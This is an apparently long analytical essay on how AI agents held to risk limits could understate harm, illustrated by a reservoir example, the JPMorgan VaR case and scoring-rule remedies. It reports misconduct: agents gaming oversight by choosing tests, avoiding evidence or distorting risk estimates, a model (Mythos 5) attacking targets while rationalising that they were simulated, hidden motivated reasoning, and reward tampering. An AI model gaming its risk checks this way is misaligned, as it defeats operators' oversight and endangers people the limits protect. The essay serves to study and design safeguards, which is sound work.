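Instead of designing a special test, the agent can run ordinary tests one after another and stop as soon as its risk estimate falls to 5%. Stopping early does not make the posterior wrong. The probability that the plan is harmless starts at 90% and stays the same on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 95% is again at most 94.7%. With a long series of weak tests, the chance is close to that maximum. Nearly all harmless plans pass at some point, and so do almost half of the harmful ones. An operator who checked the records would find every result reported and no errors in the arithmetic.

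The agent also stays within the limit, since at most 5% of the plans that pass cause harm. But a perfect test, if a free one was available, would have prevented all of that harm, and a limit on the probability of harm doesn't require the agent to use it. Applying the limit to the whole policy doesn't help either, because an agent with the perfect test could then go ahead in half of the harmful cases and cause harm 5% of the time. An agent that would lose more than 10 from the harm would choose the perfect test, but for other agents the operator needs rules about who chooses the tests and when testing ends.

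### When every answer breaks the limit

If the agent's belief is a set of probabilities and the limit applies to the upper probability, running a test can put a plan over the limit whatever the test's result.

Suppose the probability of a dangerous surge tonight is exactly 1%, which is also the limit. A warning light should come on before a surge, but the installer may have wired it backwards, so that it comes on when there is no surge coming. The wiring has nothing to do with the weather, and nobody has any basis for the probability u that it is backwards. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a surge is

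0.01(1 − u) / [0.01(1 − u) + 0.99u] if the light is on, and 0.01u / [0.01u + 0.99(1 − u)] if it is off

As u goes from 0 to 1, the first expression falls from 100% to 0 and the second rises from 0 to 100%. The upper probability therefore jumps from 1% to 100% whether the light is on or off. This is an extreme case of dilation, in which the range of probabilities widens whatever the result. Milder dilation can also break the limit. If u lies between 40% and 60%, the upper probability is about 1.5% whether the light is on or off.

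The agent may therefore fill the reservoir if it covers the light, but not if it looks. This time it gains from ignorance even if it cares about the harm as much as the operator does. It knows beforehand that looking will widen its range and make the plan forbidden.

Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that ignoring such a signal can be the right decision. Suppose an agent must predict whether an event will happen, and it knows the event's probability but not how the signal relates to it. If the probability is one third, an agent that ignores the signal predicts "no" and is wrong a third of the time. An agent that updates its whole set of probability distributions on the signal is left with every probability from 0 to 1 for the event. Its most cautious choice is then to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time. If the event's probability is 1%, the agent that ignores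 the signal is wrong 1% of the time, and the agent that updates is still wrong 50% of the time.

They prove that ignoring the signal gives the best worst-case result under two main conditions. The set must contain every joint distribution that fits the known probability, and the loss must not depend on the signal itself. Ignoring the signal also keeps the agent's forecast of its own losses correct, so the agent can't underestimate them. Their example is a doctor who learns a patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but a doctor who has no idea which neighbourhoods those are can sensibly disregard the address.

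An agent that works out the worst case only after observing the signal would pay a small fee not to see it. Teddy Seidenfeld instead took this as a sign that the decision rule is flawed, and Grünwald and Halpern also prefer to avoid it.

But letting an agent ignore signals is risky when the agent benefits from ignoring them. If installers get the wiring wrong at most 1% of the time, a surge is at least 50% likely when the light is on and at most about 0.01% likely when it is off. An agent that claimed to know nothing about the wiring could ignore a serious warning and cite the theorem as justification.

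*Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's theorem fails when beliefs are sets of probabilities, given the plausible decision theories for such beliefs, though the answer depends on how an agent plans a sequence of decisions. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) shows that free information never has negative value if the agent chooses its whole policy in advance by worst-case expected payoff and may choose policies that ignore the signal.

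An agent that isn't free to ignore a signal can be worse off for receiving it. In Iskandar's example, one action always pays 0. The other pays 1 if the signal matches a hidden state and −1 if it doesn't. The signal either always matches or never matches, and the agent doesn't know which. An agent that ignores the signal can guarantee 0 by taking the first action. An agent that must take a different action for each signal can guarantee only an average of −1/2.

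A limit on each posterior can force an agent to respond to a signal. Once the light has made the upper probability 100%, the agent can no longer fill the reservoir as it had planned. A limit on the whole policy lets the agent fill the reservoir whatever the light shows, because that policy has a risk of exactly 1% for every value of u. The objection to policy-level limits is also weaker here than with a perfect forecast, because the agent doesn't know that harm is coming when it fills the reservoir.

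The same imprecision makes it hard to say what a test is worth. Iskandar calculates the value of perfect information for a choice between two ways of managing the side effects of chemotherapy. With a single reference distribution, the value is £329 per patient. Across all the distributions that the analysis treats as admissible, it ranges from £84 to £514, and which treatment is better also varies. If a study cost £250 per patient, an agent that wanted to avoid it could correctly report that, under one admissible distribution, perfect information was worth only £84 per patient.

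## How can rewards distort a risk estimate?

An agent can avoid making a forecast and still reason honestly about its evidence. But an agent can also get a plan approved by underestimating the risk, and rewards can lower its estimate even if neither the agent nor its developer intends this.

### Reported, computed and acted-on estimates

An optimistic belief is a probability of harm lower than the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports a 3% chance of overtopping tonight, and the limit is 1%. The reservoir agent could compute 3% but report 0.8%. An inspector who can read its internal calculations might then find the right figure. The agent could also compute 0.8% and report that truthfully. Making it more honest would not correct the error in that case, because it has no better figure to disclose. Or it could compute and report 3% but choose as if the figure were 0.8%, and so break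 the limit despite reporting the risk accurately.

In the UK AI Security Institute report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 frequently attacked targets in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

### What outsiders can infer from behaviour

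An agent that leaves 20 cm of free height under a 1% limit acts as if σ were 8.6 cm. It might believe that figure, or it might believe that σ is 10 cm, which makes the risk 2.3%, and give the limit little weight.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an outsider can learn about an agent under favourable assumptions. They assume that the agent maximises a payoff the outsider can observe, and that it acts on a causal model of the world that correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where the agent trained.

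The main example is a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two causal models fit everything the AI has seen, but the better treatment for these patients is different under each model. As far as an outsider can tell, the AI might believe that the second treatment raises the chance of a good outcome by up to 80 percentage points, or lowers it by up to 40. An outsider who knows only that something in the environment has changed, but not how, can't rule out any decision.

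Bellot and colleagues also ask what an outsider can infer about the harm an agent believes it causes. They count a decision as harmful to someone who would have been better off under a default decision. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, but the success rates limit how common harm can be. Suppose a plan and the default, doing nothing, both turn out well in 98% of cases. The agent may believe that the same 2% go badly either way, so the plan harms nobody. Or it may believe that the plan rescues those 2% and harms a different 2%. If the operator has set a 1% limit on this harm, the agent's behaviour can't show whether it believes it is within the limit. (These bounds follow from the definition. The formula printed in the paper gives different bounds, which can't be right, because a decision identical to the default, with a 90% success rate, would then count as harmful at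 least 80% of the time.) Beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer, because any behaviour is compatible with an agent that believes it is perfectly fair.

All this assumes that the agent's beliefs about familiar decisions are accurate, but a reward may have distorted them. Bellot and colleagues relax the assumption by letting those beliefs differ from the observed frequencies by a total variation distance of up to 0.1. In the medical example, the 80 points become 88 and the 40 become 55. Lowering a risk estimate from 3% to 1% is a distance of only 0.02, which is far too small to notice in such an analysis but can be enough to get a plan approved.

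### A model of wishful thinking

Economists have modelled how an agent might come to hold a belief because it is pleasant. In Burgh and Melo's *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2024), which builds on work by Bracha and Brown and by Caplin and Leahy, people enjoy expecting good outcomes but also care about accuracy. Let p be the belief that the evidence supports, q the belief the agent adopts, and u(y) the payoff from outcome y. The agent chooses q to maximise

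Σ q(y) u(y) − κ D(q‖p)

where D is a measure of divergence and κ is the price of inaccuracy. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the solution is

q\*(y) = p(y) exp[u(y)/κ] / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) exp[u(y)/κ]

To see why, replace p(y) in the objective with Z q\*(y) exp[−u(y)/κ]. The payoffs cancel, and the objective becomes

κ ln Z − κ D(q‖q\*)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is highest when the divergence is zero, at q = q\*.

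Suppose a plan gives a reward of 10 if all goes well and 0 if there is harm, and the chance of harm given the evidence is 3%. With κ = 9, the agent multiplies the odds of harm by exp(−10/9), or about one third, and so believes the chance is 1%.

An agent that guards against errors in its model instead imagines an opponent who chooses q to minimise the expected payoff plus κ times the divergence. The opponent's choice is proportional to p(y) exp[−u(y)/κ], which is the same formula with the sign reversed. In the example, this raises the chance of harm from 3% to 8.6%. In *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking*, Burgh and Melo (2025) describe the contrast as one between a max-max problem, in which the agent picks both the action and the most pleasant belief, and the max-min problem of robust decision-making.

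With the Kullback-Leibler penalty, the agent never reduces a possible outcome's probability to zero. The second paper considers a penalty that allows this. The agent can distort probabilities without penalty, but it cannot multiply any outcome's probability by more than 1/(1 − α). It then ignores the worst outcomes, up to a total probability of α, and averages the rest. With α = 3%, an agent facing a 3% chance of harm believes the chance is zero.

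In both papers the agent chooses a separate belief for each action, so its beliefs can contradict each other. Such an agent managing a reservoir could treat a storm as unlikely when it considers filling the reservoir to a high level, and as likely when it considers selling emergency storage to a neighbouring dam.

### What a risk limit adds

The agent in the last example underestimates the harm because the harm would reduce its reward. A risk limit gives it a reason to underestimate the harm even if the harm wouldn't affect its reward.

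Suppose the plan pays 10 whether or not there is harm. Without the limit, every outcome has the same payoff and the formula gives q = p, so the agent has no reason to distort its belief. With a limit of 1%, an honest estimate of 3% earns nothing. Lowering the estimate to 1% earns the full 10, at a cost of

κ [0.01 ln(0.01/0.03) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.97)] ≈ 0.0092κ

The agent will therefore distort its estimate unless κ is above about 1,085. A κ that high represents a strong preference for accuracy, since with the same κ and no limit, an agent that would lose 10 if the harm occurred would lower its estimate only from 3% to 2.97%.

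Estimates just above the limit are the easiest to shift. The penalty for lowering an estimate from 1.1% to 1% is only 0.000047κ, so κ would have to exceed 200,000 to prevent it. The penalty also shrinks as the limit gets stricter, because the divergence gives little weight to rare events. When ε is small, the penalty for lowering an estimate from three times the limit to the limit is roughly 0.9εκ. For a limit of 1% a year, or 0.0027% a night, this penalty is about 370 times smaller than for a limit of 1% a night.

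Such errors can take a long time to correct from experience. Suppose an agent puts the risk at the limit of 1% a night when it is really 3%. On average, it takes about 230 nights of records before the evidence favours 3% over 1% by 20 to 1, or about 230 years if the same percentages are yearly risks.

### How training can do the same

Training can distort an AI agent's risk estimate even if the agent doesn't enjoy looking forward to good outcomes. This can happen when a world model is trained partly for accurate predictions and partly for the reward its plans earn. A developer might have a good reason to train it this way, since a model trained only to predict uses much of its capacity on details that don't affect any decision.

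In the reservoir, the agent's model estimates σ, and this estimate and the limit determine the free height. If a random change to the model lowers the estimate, the agent stores more water and earns more reward. Training strengthens whatever came before a high reward, including this change, and weakens changes that raise the estimate and make the agent store less. Unlike the optimizer's curse, this process changes the model itself, so every later search for plans starts from lower estimates.

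The size of the shift depends on how training weighs the two goals. Say the forecast errors really are normal with σ = 10 cm. Each night the model scores the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the actual error, minus an amount b for each centimetre of free height. If the limit requires a margin of k standard deviations, the estimate s settles where

100/s³ − 1/s = bk

When b = 0, s is 10 cm, which is correct. When b = 0.0112 and the limit is 1% a night, s is 9 cm, so the agent leaves 20.9 cm instead of 23.3 cm and the true risk is 1.8%.

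For a limit of 1% a year, k rises from 2.33 to 4.03, so each centimetre taken off s frees more storage. With the same b, the estimate falls further, to 8.5 cm. The true risk is then about 0.03% a night, which is 11 times the limit and amounts to nearly 11% a year. A stricter limit both strengthens the incentive to lower the estimate and makes a given error more dangerous.

Subtracting the damage from the reward whenever water overtops the dam would push the estimate back up, but only if training includes such nights. A sample of 1,000 nights would probably contain none. A simulator could supply more nights, but only with storms that its designers thought of.

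The calculation shows the direction of the effect, but its size in a real agent would depend on details such as how much of the reward signal reaches the part of the system that estimates risk. If the developer trains that part separately and only on prediction, rewards cannot distort its estimates in this way, although the agent can still search for plans whose risk the estimator gets wrong.

### Language models that argue toward an answer

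Language models can also settle on an answer and then produce reasons for it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning when people do it. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. They counted a model's reasoning as motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer when it saw the hint. They focused on cases where the model's written reasoning never mentioned the hint.

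They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe could predict a switch about as well as another language model, GPT-5 nano, that read the full reasoning. After the model had finished, the probe did better than GPT-5 nano. In two of the three models, a probe could also identify, more than 86% of the time, which answer the hint had favoured, even though the text didn't mention it. Someone who reads an agent's explanation of a risk estimate may therefore miss what produced the estimate.

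The models resisted hints most often on algebra problems and followed them most readily on common-sense questions. This suggests that answers shift more when a question leaves room for judgement, as questions about the probability of a harm that has never happened usually do. But Mirtaheri and Belkin tested hints, not payoffs, and their models chose among fixed answers instead of estimating probabilities. Their labels also depended on asking the same question twice, with and without the hint. Doing the same for a risk estimate would require asking the agent for the probability in a setting where it had nothing to gain from a low answer.

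The investigation of Mythos 5 offers a closer example of a belief that makes a harmful act seem permissible. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. If they were, the attack would harm nobody. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. It remains unclear whether the false belief led to the attacks or only accompanied them. Correcting it would prevent the attacks only if they depended on it.

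### JPMorgan's new model

In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase was enforcing a risk limit using its own estimate. A portfolio's 95% value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss it should exceed on only 5% of trading days. A VaR limit of $95 million is therefore a risk limit with ε = 5%, where the harm is losing more than $95 million in a day.

That limit applied to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested excess deposits and had built up a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. In *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the events from nearly 90,000 documents. On 16 January the office exceeded its limit. It also pushed the whole bank over a separate $125 million limit for four days.

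The office could have reduced its positions, but that was expensive. In late 2011 the bank had told it to lower a related figure that determines how much capital a bank must hold. The traders estimated that selling positions would cost between $400 million and $516 million, according to a letter to regulators from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. One manager planned to lower the figure by $13 billion and expected $7 billion of that to come from changing risk models and only $2 billion from reducing the portfolio.

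The office dealt with the VaR limit in a similar way. Senior executives raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month, while the office hurried a new VaR model through approval. The model's designer, Patrick Hagan, worked with the traders and had never built a VaR model before. When the new model took effect for 27 January, it put the office's VaR at $66 million, while the old model gave $132 million for the same positions. The bank did not lower the limit to match.

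By the end of March the portfolio had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion, and the office never exceeded its VaR limit again. On 6 April its VaR was $68 million under the new model, but would have been $192 million under the old one. The trades lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. In May the bank went back to the old model.

The staff had some reason to distrust the old model. Losses should have exceeded a 95% VaR on 12 or 13 days a year, but Hagan told the Subcommittee that this had not happened once in the previous year. If the days were independent, the chance of this under a correct model would be less than 1 in 300,000, so the old figures were probably too high for the previous year's portfolio. But that was weak support for halving them while the portfolio was changing fast, and Hagan did not know exactly why the new model gave lower results. Investigators later found a calculation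 error that had probably halved the volatility in the new model.

The Subcommittee concluded that a key motive for the new model was to produce lower figures, whereas the bank said it wanted more accurate ones. Both can be true, because someone who gains from a low estimate and sincerely thinks the current one is too high will look for the errors that raise it. Suppose a model has five errors that each raise the estimate by 10% and five that each lower it by 10%, so they nearly cancel. Correcting only the five that raise it fixes real errors but leaves the estimate 41% too low.

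The traders' private views differed from the reported figure. In notes on this period, the trader in charge of the portfolio wrote that by 24 January the portfolio had begun to "lose money in an uncontrollable way". In late February, a separate stress model, which the bank had not changed, estimated a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year. The office's chief market risk officer called those results "garbage". Hagan then proposed dividing the positions between two risk models in whatever way gave the lowest total, and the bank accepted a limited version.

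### Do other banks underestimate their risk?

One bank's failure could be bad luck or bad management. Researchers have also looked for a pattern across banks that calculate their own risk.

*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng, 2017) compares the VaR that banks reported with their later trading losses. When a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported VaR substantially more often in the next quarter. A bank short of capital gains more from reporting a low VaR, because a higher figure would require it to hold capital it doesn't have. The underreporting was more frequent at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under strain, which is when accurate figures mattered most.

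Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German lending in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). New rules had allowed banks to set capital requirements with their own models. Banks moved their loan portfolios to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the two systems at the same time. The banks' models systematically understated the risk of default, especially at banks with more to gain. An earlier version of the study put the difference between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. It also found that banks charged higher interest on loans made under the new system, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier and set interest rates using a more accurate estimate than the one they gave the regulator.

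### From banks to AI agents

The reservoir agent shares the main features of these cases. It calculates the figure that determines what it may do, it earns more when that figure is low, and there are usually honest reasons to revise a model. The Senate investigators also found that pressure to change the model was strongest when the office was over its limit, as the wishful-thinking model predicts.

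But the bank's traders had careers and bonuses to protect and could see how a lower figure would help them. An agent's world model has no such motive unless training or design connects it to the reward. If developers train the model only on prediction, the bank studies give little reason to expect it to understate the risk. If training also uses reward, the model's estimates could drift without anyone, including the agent, aiming for a particular figure.

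JPMorgan's change also left evidence. Several people discussed the new model by email, a review group approved it, and the bank could still run the old model on the same positions. An agent that keeps learning may change its model thousands of times, with no single change large enough to attract attention. Developers have an advantage over the bank's supervisors because they can easily save a copy of an earlier model and compare its estimates with the current ones. A difference would not show which model is right, because the agent may have learned something true in the meantime.

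Banks also get feedback much sooner than many AI agents would. Losses exceed a correct daily 95% VaR about once a month, so a bank that counts these failures will soon see too many if its model halves the risk estimate. JPMorgan dropped its new model after four months. A reservoir agent with a limit of 1% a year could estimate its risk at 1% when the true risk was 10%, and still have a 90% chance of getting through its first year without overtopping.

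## How can the incentive to be optimistic be removed?

An operator can penalize the agent for an optimistic report by more than it gains from permission, or can prevent the reward for permission from influencing the risk estimate. Paying for accurate forecasts is the oldest version of the first approach.

### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule pays a forecaster an amount S(q, y) that depends on its report q and the outcome y. The rule is proper if a forecaster that believes p can't expect to earn more by reporting anything else. It is strictly proper if every other report earns less in expectation. With y = 1 for harm and y = 0 for no harm, two strictly proper rules are:

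- the quadratic score, −(q − y)²;
- the logarithmic score, which is ln q if there is harm and ln(1 − q) if there is none.

A forecaster that believes p but reports q expects a worse score than if it had reported p. The expected loss is (p − q)² under the quadratic score and the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p‖q) under the logarithmic score.

When a harm is rare, understating its probability lowers the agent's expected score very little under either rule. Suppose the limit is 1%, the agent believes that a plan has a 3% risk, and permission is worth B to it. Reporting 1% lowers its expected score by 0.0004 under the quadratic score, so the operator has to multiply the score by 2,500B to remove the incentive to lie. Under the logarithmic score the reduction is 0.0132, and multiplying by 76B is enough.

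| Agent's belief | Limit it has to report | Quadratic weight needed | Logarithmic weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 2,500B | 76B |
| 1.1% | 1% | 1,000,000B | 20,000B |
| 0.0082% a night | 0.0027% a night (1% a year) | 333 million B | 28,000B |

No finite weight makes honest reporting the agent's best choice for every belief just above the limit. But the operator can calculate how far the agent will understate the risk and lower the approval threshold to compensate. With a logarithmic weight of 76B, an agent that believes the risk is 1% will report as little as 0.11% to get permission, and an agent that believes the risk is higher will not go that low. If the operator approves only reports of 0.11% or less, the approved plans are those the agent believes to be within the real limit of 1%. This works only if the operator knows B, the value of permission to the agent. If that value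 is twice what the operator thinks, plans with a believed risk of up to about 1.5% will be approved.

The agent also has to be able to pay the penalty. At a weight of 76B, if the agent reports a 1% chance of overtopping and water then overtops the dam, it loses 350B, which could bankrupt a company. Developers can put a penalty of any size into an AI agent's reward, but the agent learns from it only if its training includes nights when water overtops the dam.

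### Forecasts that prevent their own test

These calculations assume that the operator sees the outcome whatever the agent reports. But a report of 3% stops the plan, so nobody learns whether it would have caused harm.

Scoring only the plans that go ahead can give the agent an incentive to overstate risk. With the weight of 76B, if the agent believes a plan has a risk of exactly 1% and reports it honestly, it earns B from the plan and an expected score of −4.3B, for a total of −3.3B. The agent would do better to report 2% and have its plan refused.

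Scores can distort forecasts even if the forecaster doesn't care which action the operator takes. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The company runs a decision market, in which experts forecast the result of each option and earn a score for improving on the previous forecast of the option chosen. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind can't make a profit, the company picks solar, which is the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for improving the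 solar forecast. (The paper's quadratic score is twice the one above.)

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out this problem in 2010 and showed that no deterministic way of choosing the action gives a single expert a strict incentive to be accurate. Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market gives a strict incentive only if the decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen, however small. The decision maker then divides each score by the probability it had given to the action it took. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare for all the questions if any of them might be graded and the questions less likely to be graded count for more.

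For a risk limit, this means the operator must sometimes carry out plans that the agent has reported as too dangerous. If the operator does so one time in 1,000, a plan with a 3% risk adds 0.003 percentage points to the chance of overtopping. That is negligible under a limit of 1% a night, but it exceeds the whole nightly allowance under a limit of 1% a year. The penalty for harm after a report of 3% also rises from about 270B to 270,000B. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the general trade-off, in which small probabilities lead to highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses.

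One way to avoid the lottery, described in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), is to have several agents report at the same time without seeing each other's reports. None of them then knows what the decision will be, and under certain conditions this uncertainty makes the random choice unnecessary. Copies of one AI model could probably guess each other's reports, so they would be poorly suited to such a panel.

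Chen and colleagues also show that a decision maker can ask one expert to recommend an action instead of forecasting the results of every action. This needs no random choice, provided the decision maker's preferences satisfy a convexity condition. With one plan and a safe default, a fine of B/ε for harm is enough. Under a 1% limit, the fine is 100B. An agent that believes the risk is p then expects B − 100Bp from going ahead, which is positive only if p is below 1%. The operator again has to know B, because with the same fine, an agent that values permission at 3B will accept risks of up to 3%.

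In 2012, Craig Boutilier proposed a different payment for experts who care which action the decision maker takes. It compensates them whenever the decision goes against their interests. If the operator pays the agent B for each refused plan, the agent gains nothing by lying to get permission, and even a small score is enough to keep its forecast honest. But being paid for refusals also gives the agent a reason to propose dangerous plans.

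Boutilier's model assumes that the event in the forecast doesn't depend on the action. The reservoir operator can come close to this by scoring the agent's forecast of the water level, which everyone can see each morning, instead of its forecast of overtopping. If the agent believes σ is 10 cm but wants to leave only 20 cm of free height under a 1% limit, it has to report a σ of 8.6 cm. A logarithmic score on the exact water level needs a weight of 40B to deter this, while a score on overtopping alone needs 166B. If the agent understates σ by the same amount under a limit of 1% a year, the first weight is still 40B and the second rises to 2,800B.

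The saving disappears if the agent may report a distribution of any shape, because it can then describe ordinary nights accurately and trim only the tail. If the operator requires a normal distribution, the agent can't do that, but its forecast will leave out the storms.

### Reports that are ranges

An honest agent's evidence may support only a range of probabilities, such as 0.2% to 3%. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) ask whether any score can reward the agent for reporting that range. In their basic setting, the agent prefers one report to another only if it expects a higher score under every distribution its evidence supports.

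They prove that no score is strictly proper for such reports, and that a merely proper score must be the same whatever the agent reports. Part of the reason is that a proper score can't penalize honesty, whether the forecaster honestly reports a range or a single probability. If the true probability is 3%, the agent's expected score from reporting its range must be at least as high as from reporting exactly 3%. But for a forecaster that firmly believes 3%, the expected score from reporting 3% must be at least as high as from reporting the range. The two expected scores are therefore equal, so the agent gains nothing by admitting what it doesn't know. Comparing every precise report with the widest possible range in the same way shows that the score can't depend on the report at all.

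Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane reached a similar impossibility result in 2012. As Singh and colleagues summarise it, a continuous score for imprecise forecasts must either weaken the incentive for honesty or let more precise forecasts dominate some imprecise ones. Later researchers warned that such scores can reward false precision.

Singh and colleagues get round the result by involving the operator who uses the forecast. An operator given a range of probabilities needs a rule for turning it into a decision, such as averaging the two ends or taking the worst case. If the agent knows the rule, it can hide its range by reporting the single number that leads to the same decision. The operator announces only a probability distribution over rules, then draws one after the agent has reported. Each rule puts weight λ on one end of the range and 1 − λ on the other. The operator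 takes the best action for the resulting probability and pays the agent a fixed fee plus a share of the payoff. The agent does best by reporting its true range, because a false one leads to a worse action for some values of λ, and the operator might draw any of them.

This requires decisions with enough options that different probabilities call for different actions. Choosing how many centimetres of free height to leave in a reservoir may qualify. A yes-or-no decision about permission is too coarse, because ranges of 2% to 4% and 2% to 5% both lead to a refusal whatever the weight. The agent must also weigh its own beliefs by whichever rule the operator draws, and must have no stake in the decision beyond its share.

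The operator also gives up the guarantee that a plan's upper probability is within the limit. If λ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, a plan with a range of 0.2% to 3% passes a 1% limit in 29% of draws. An operator who wants that guarantee can't use this method as it stands.

### Betting for permission

A regulator could also ask the developer of an AI system to risk money on the system's safety. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which a provider pays a fee C to enter the market and picks a licence from a menu. The licence pays revenue that depends on how the model performs on test data, up to a maximum R. The regulator wants a menu where no licence lets a provider recover its fee, on average, if its model breaks the rules, but at least one lets a provider make a profit if its model complies.

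An ordinary pass-or-fail test can miss both goals. Suppose entry costs 15 and a pass is worth 100. If the test wrongly passes 20% of non-compliant models, their providers expect a return of 20 for a cost of 15, so they all apply and a fifth of them succeed. If the regulator makes the test so strict that even compliant models pass only 10% of the time, the providers of those models expect only 10 and stay away as well.

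Singh and colleagues prove that a menu with both properties exists exactly when the non-compliant distributions form a credal set, meaning one that is closed and convex. A licence's expected revenue under a mixture of two distributions is the weighted average of its expected revenues under each, so a licence that loses money under two non-compliant distributions also loses money under any mixture of them. If some such mixture complies, no menu can admit its provider and exclude the providers of the other two. If the set is closed and convex, a flat boundary separates each compliant distribution from all the non-compliant ones, and that boundary defines a licence on which the compliant distribution's provider profits.

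A single risk limit meets the condition, provided a model exactly at the limit counts as non-compliant, but two separate limits do not. Suppose an agent must keep the risk of flooding and the risk of a water shortage below 1% each. One model has a 1.5% risk of flooding and no risk of shortage, and another has the reverse. Each model breaks one of the limits, but a provider that picks between them with equal probability has a 0.75% risk of each harm and complies. The chance of some harm is still 1.5%. A single limit on the chance of either harm removes the problem. Singh and colleagues list worst-case performance across subgroups among the measures that suit their scheme, but a minimum accuracy for every group has the same defect, because two models that each fail a different group can pass when mixed.

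For a risk limit, the licence can take the form of a repeated bet. Its value starts at C, and each night the regulator multiplies it by

1 + λ(ε − Y)

where Y is 1 if there is harm and 0 otherwise, and the provider chooses the stake λ in advance. If the true risk is ε or more, the value can't rise on average, whatever the provider stakes. With a limit of 1% and a true risk of 0.1%, the stake that gives the fastest long-run growth raises the value by 0.9% after a safe night and cuts it by 90% after an overtopping. At that rate the value typically doubles in about 103 nights. With a limit of 1% a year and a risk one tenth of that, doubling takes about 103 years, and few providers would wait that long for their fee.

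Singh and colleagues ran three experiments with simulated providers. In the first, the rules prohibited three distributions over three outcomes, and a provider mixed them in equal parts. A regulator who compared the mixture separately with each prohibited distribution granted a licence, but one who tested it against the whole credal set did not.

The second test used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A model trained in the usual way tended to judge the bird by its background, which the rules prohibited, and a model trained with a more robust method relied on the background less. After 300 images for calibration, the robust model's licence grew to the maximum revenue of 250, while the other model's licence never recovered the fee of 15. Nearly all the difference came from birds on the wrong background. But the regulator had built the prohibited set from an ordinarily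 trained model mixed with random guesses, so the test shows only that the scheme can detect a kind of violation the regulator already knew about.

The third experiment limited the gap between two groups' rates of positive decisions to 0.6. A provider with a gap of 0.4 took part, and one with a gap of 0.6 did not. The bet was on how often the decisions differed for a pair of people, one from each group. This measure can be far stricter than the limit on the gap. For example, a model that approves half of each group at random has no gap, but its decisions differ for half of the pairs, so it would fail any limit below 0.5 on this measure.

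Two assumptions matter most for AI agents. The first is that the licence is the provider's only gain, because a provider that profits from the model in some other way may be willing to lose the fee. The second is that the provider knows its model's real risk. A bet discourages a provider from reporting a figure it doesn't believe, but one that believes the risk is 0.1% when it is 3% will still take the bet and discover its mistake only when the first flood happens.

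### Keeping the reward away from the estimate

Developers can deal with sincere optimism earlier, by training the risk estimator only on how well it predicts and letting a separate part of the system, the actor, pursue reward. In the training example above, a small reward for storing water lowered the estimate of σ from 10 cm to 9 cm. When the estimator is trained separately, its reward for storing water is zero.

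Even if every estimator is trained honestly, developers can still end up with an optimistic one if they select by earnings. Suppose they train ten estimators, each on a different 200 nights, and keep the one whose agent earns the most, which is the one with the lowest estimate of σ. Each estimate has a typical error of 5%, so the lowest of the ten will be nearly 8% too low on average. The true risk is then about 1.6% a night if the limit is 1% a night, and 3.6 times the limit if the limit is 1% a year. Developers should choose among estimators by predictive accuracy on fresh data, without looking at earnings.

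The same separation applies to the settings around the estimator. An agent can get more plans approved by choosing the Wasserstein radius, prior or tests, so someone else has to set these before any results come in. That person can choose a pessimistic prior, or limit the risk of the whole policy so that the agent has less reason to avoid evidence, though both have the drawbacks described earlier.

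The actor also decides where the data come from, so even an honest estimator may learn nothing about what happens when the reservoir is nearly full on a stormy night. The operator can order measurements on stormy nights too, such as how far each storm raises the water when the reservoir is half empty and measuring carries little risk.

### Rewards based on beliefs

Even if the estimator is trained separately, an agent might interfere with the estimator or its inputs. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse when an agent has a reason to do so. They draw causal diagrams and look for any path from the agent's action through the reward process to a higher reward.

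A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and so stop driving. An agent rewarded for seeing diamonds in a goal area could earn the reward by taping pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Bill Hibbard suggested in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's belief about the world instead of its latest observation. The agent that taped a picture to its lens would then earn no reward, because it would still believe that the goal area was empty. Similarly, an agent that raised a reservoir's probes to get a lower reading would still believe that the water was too high.

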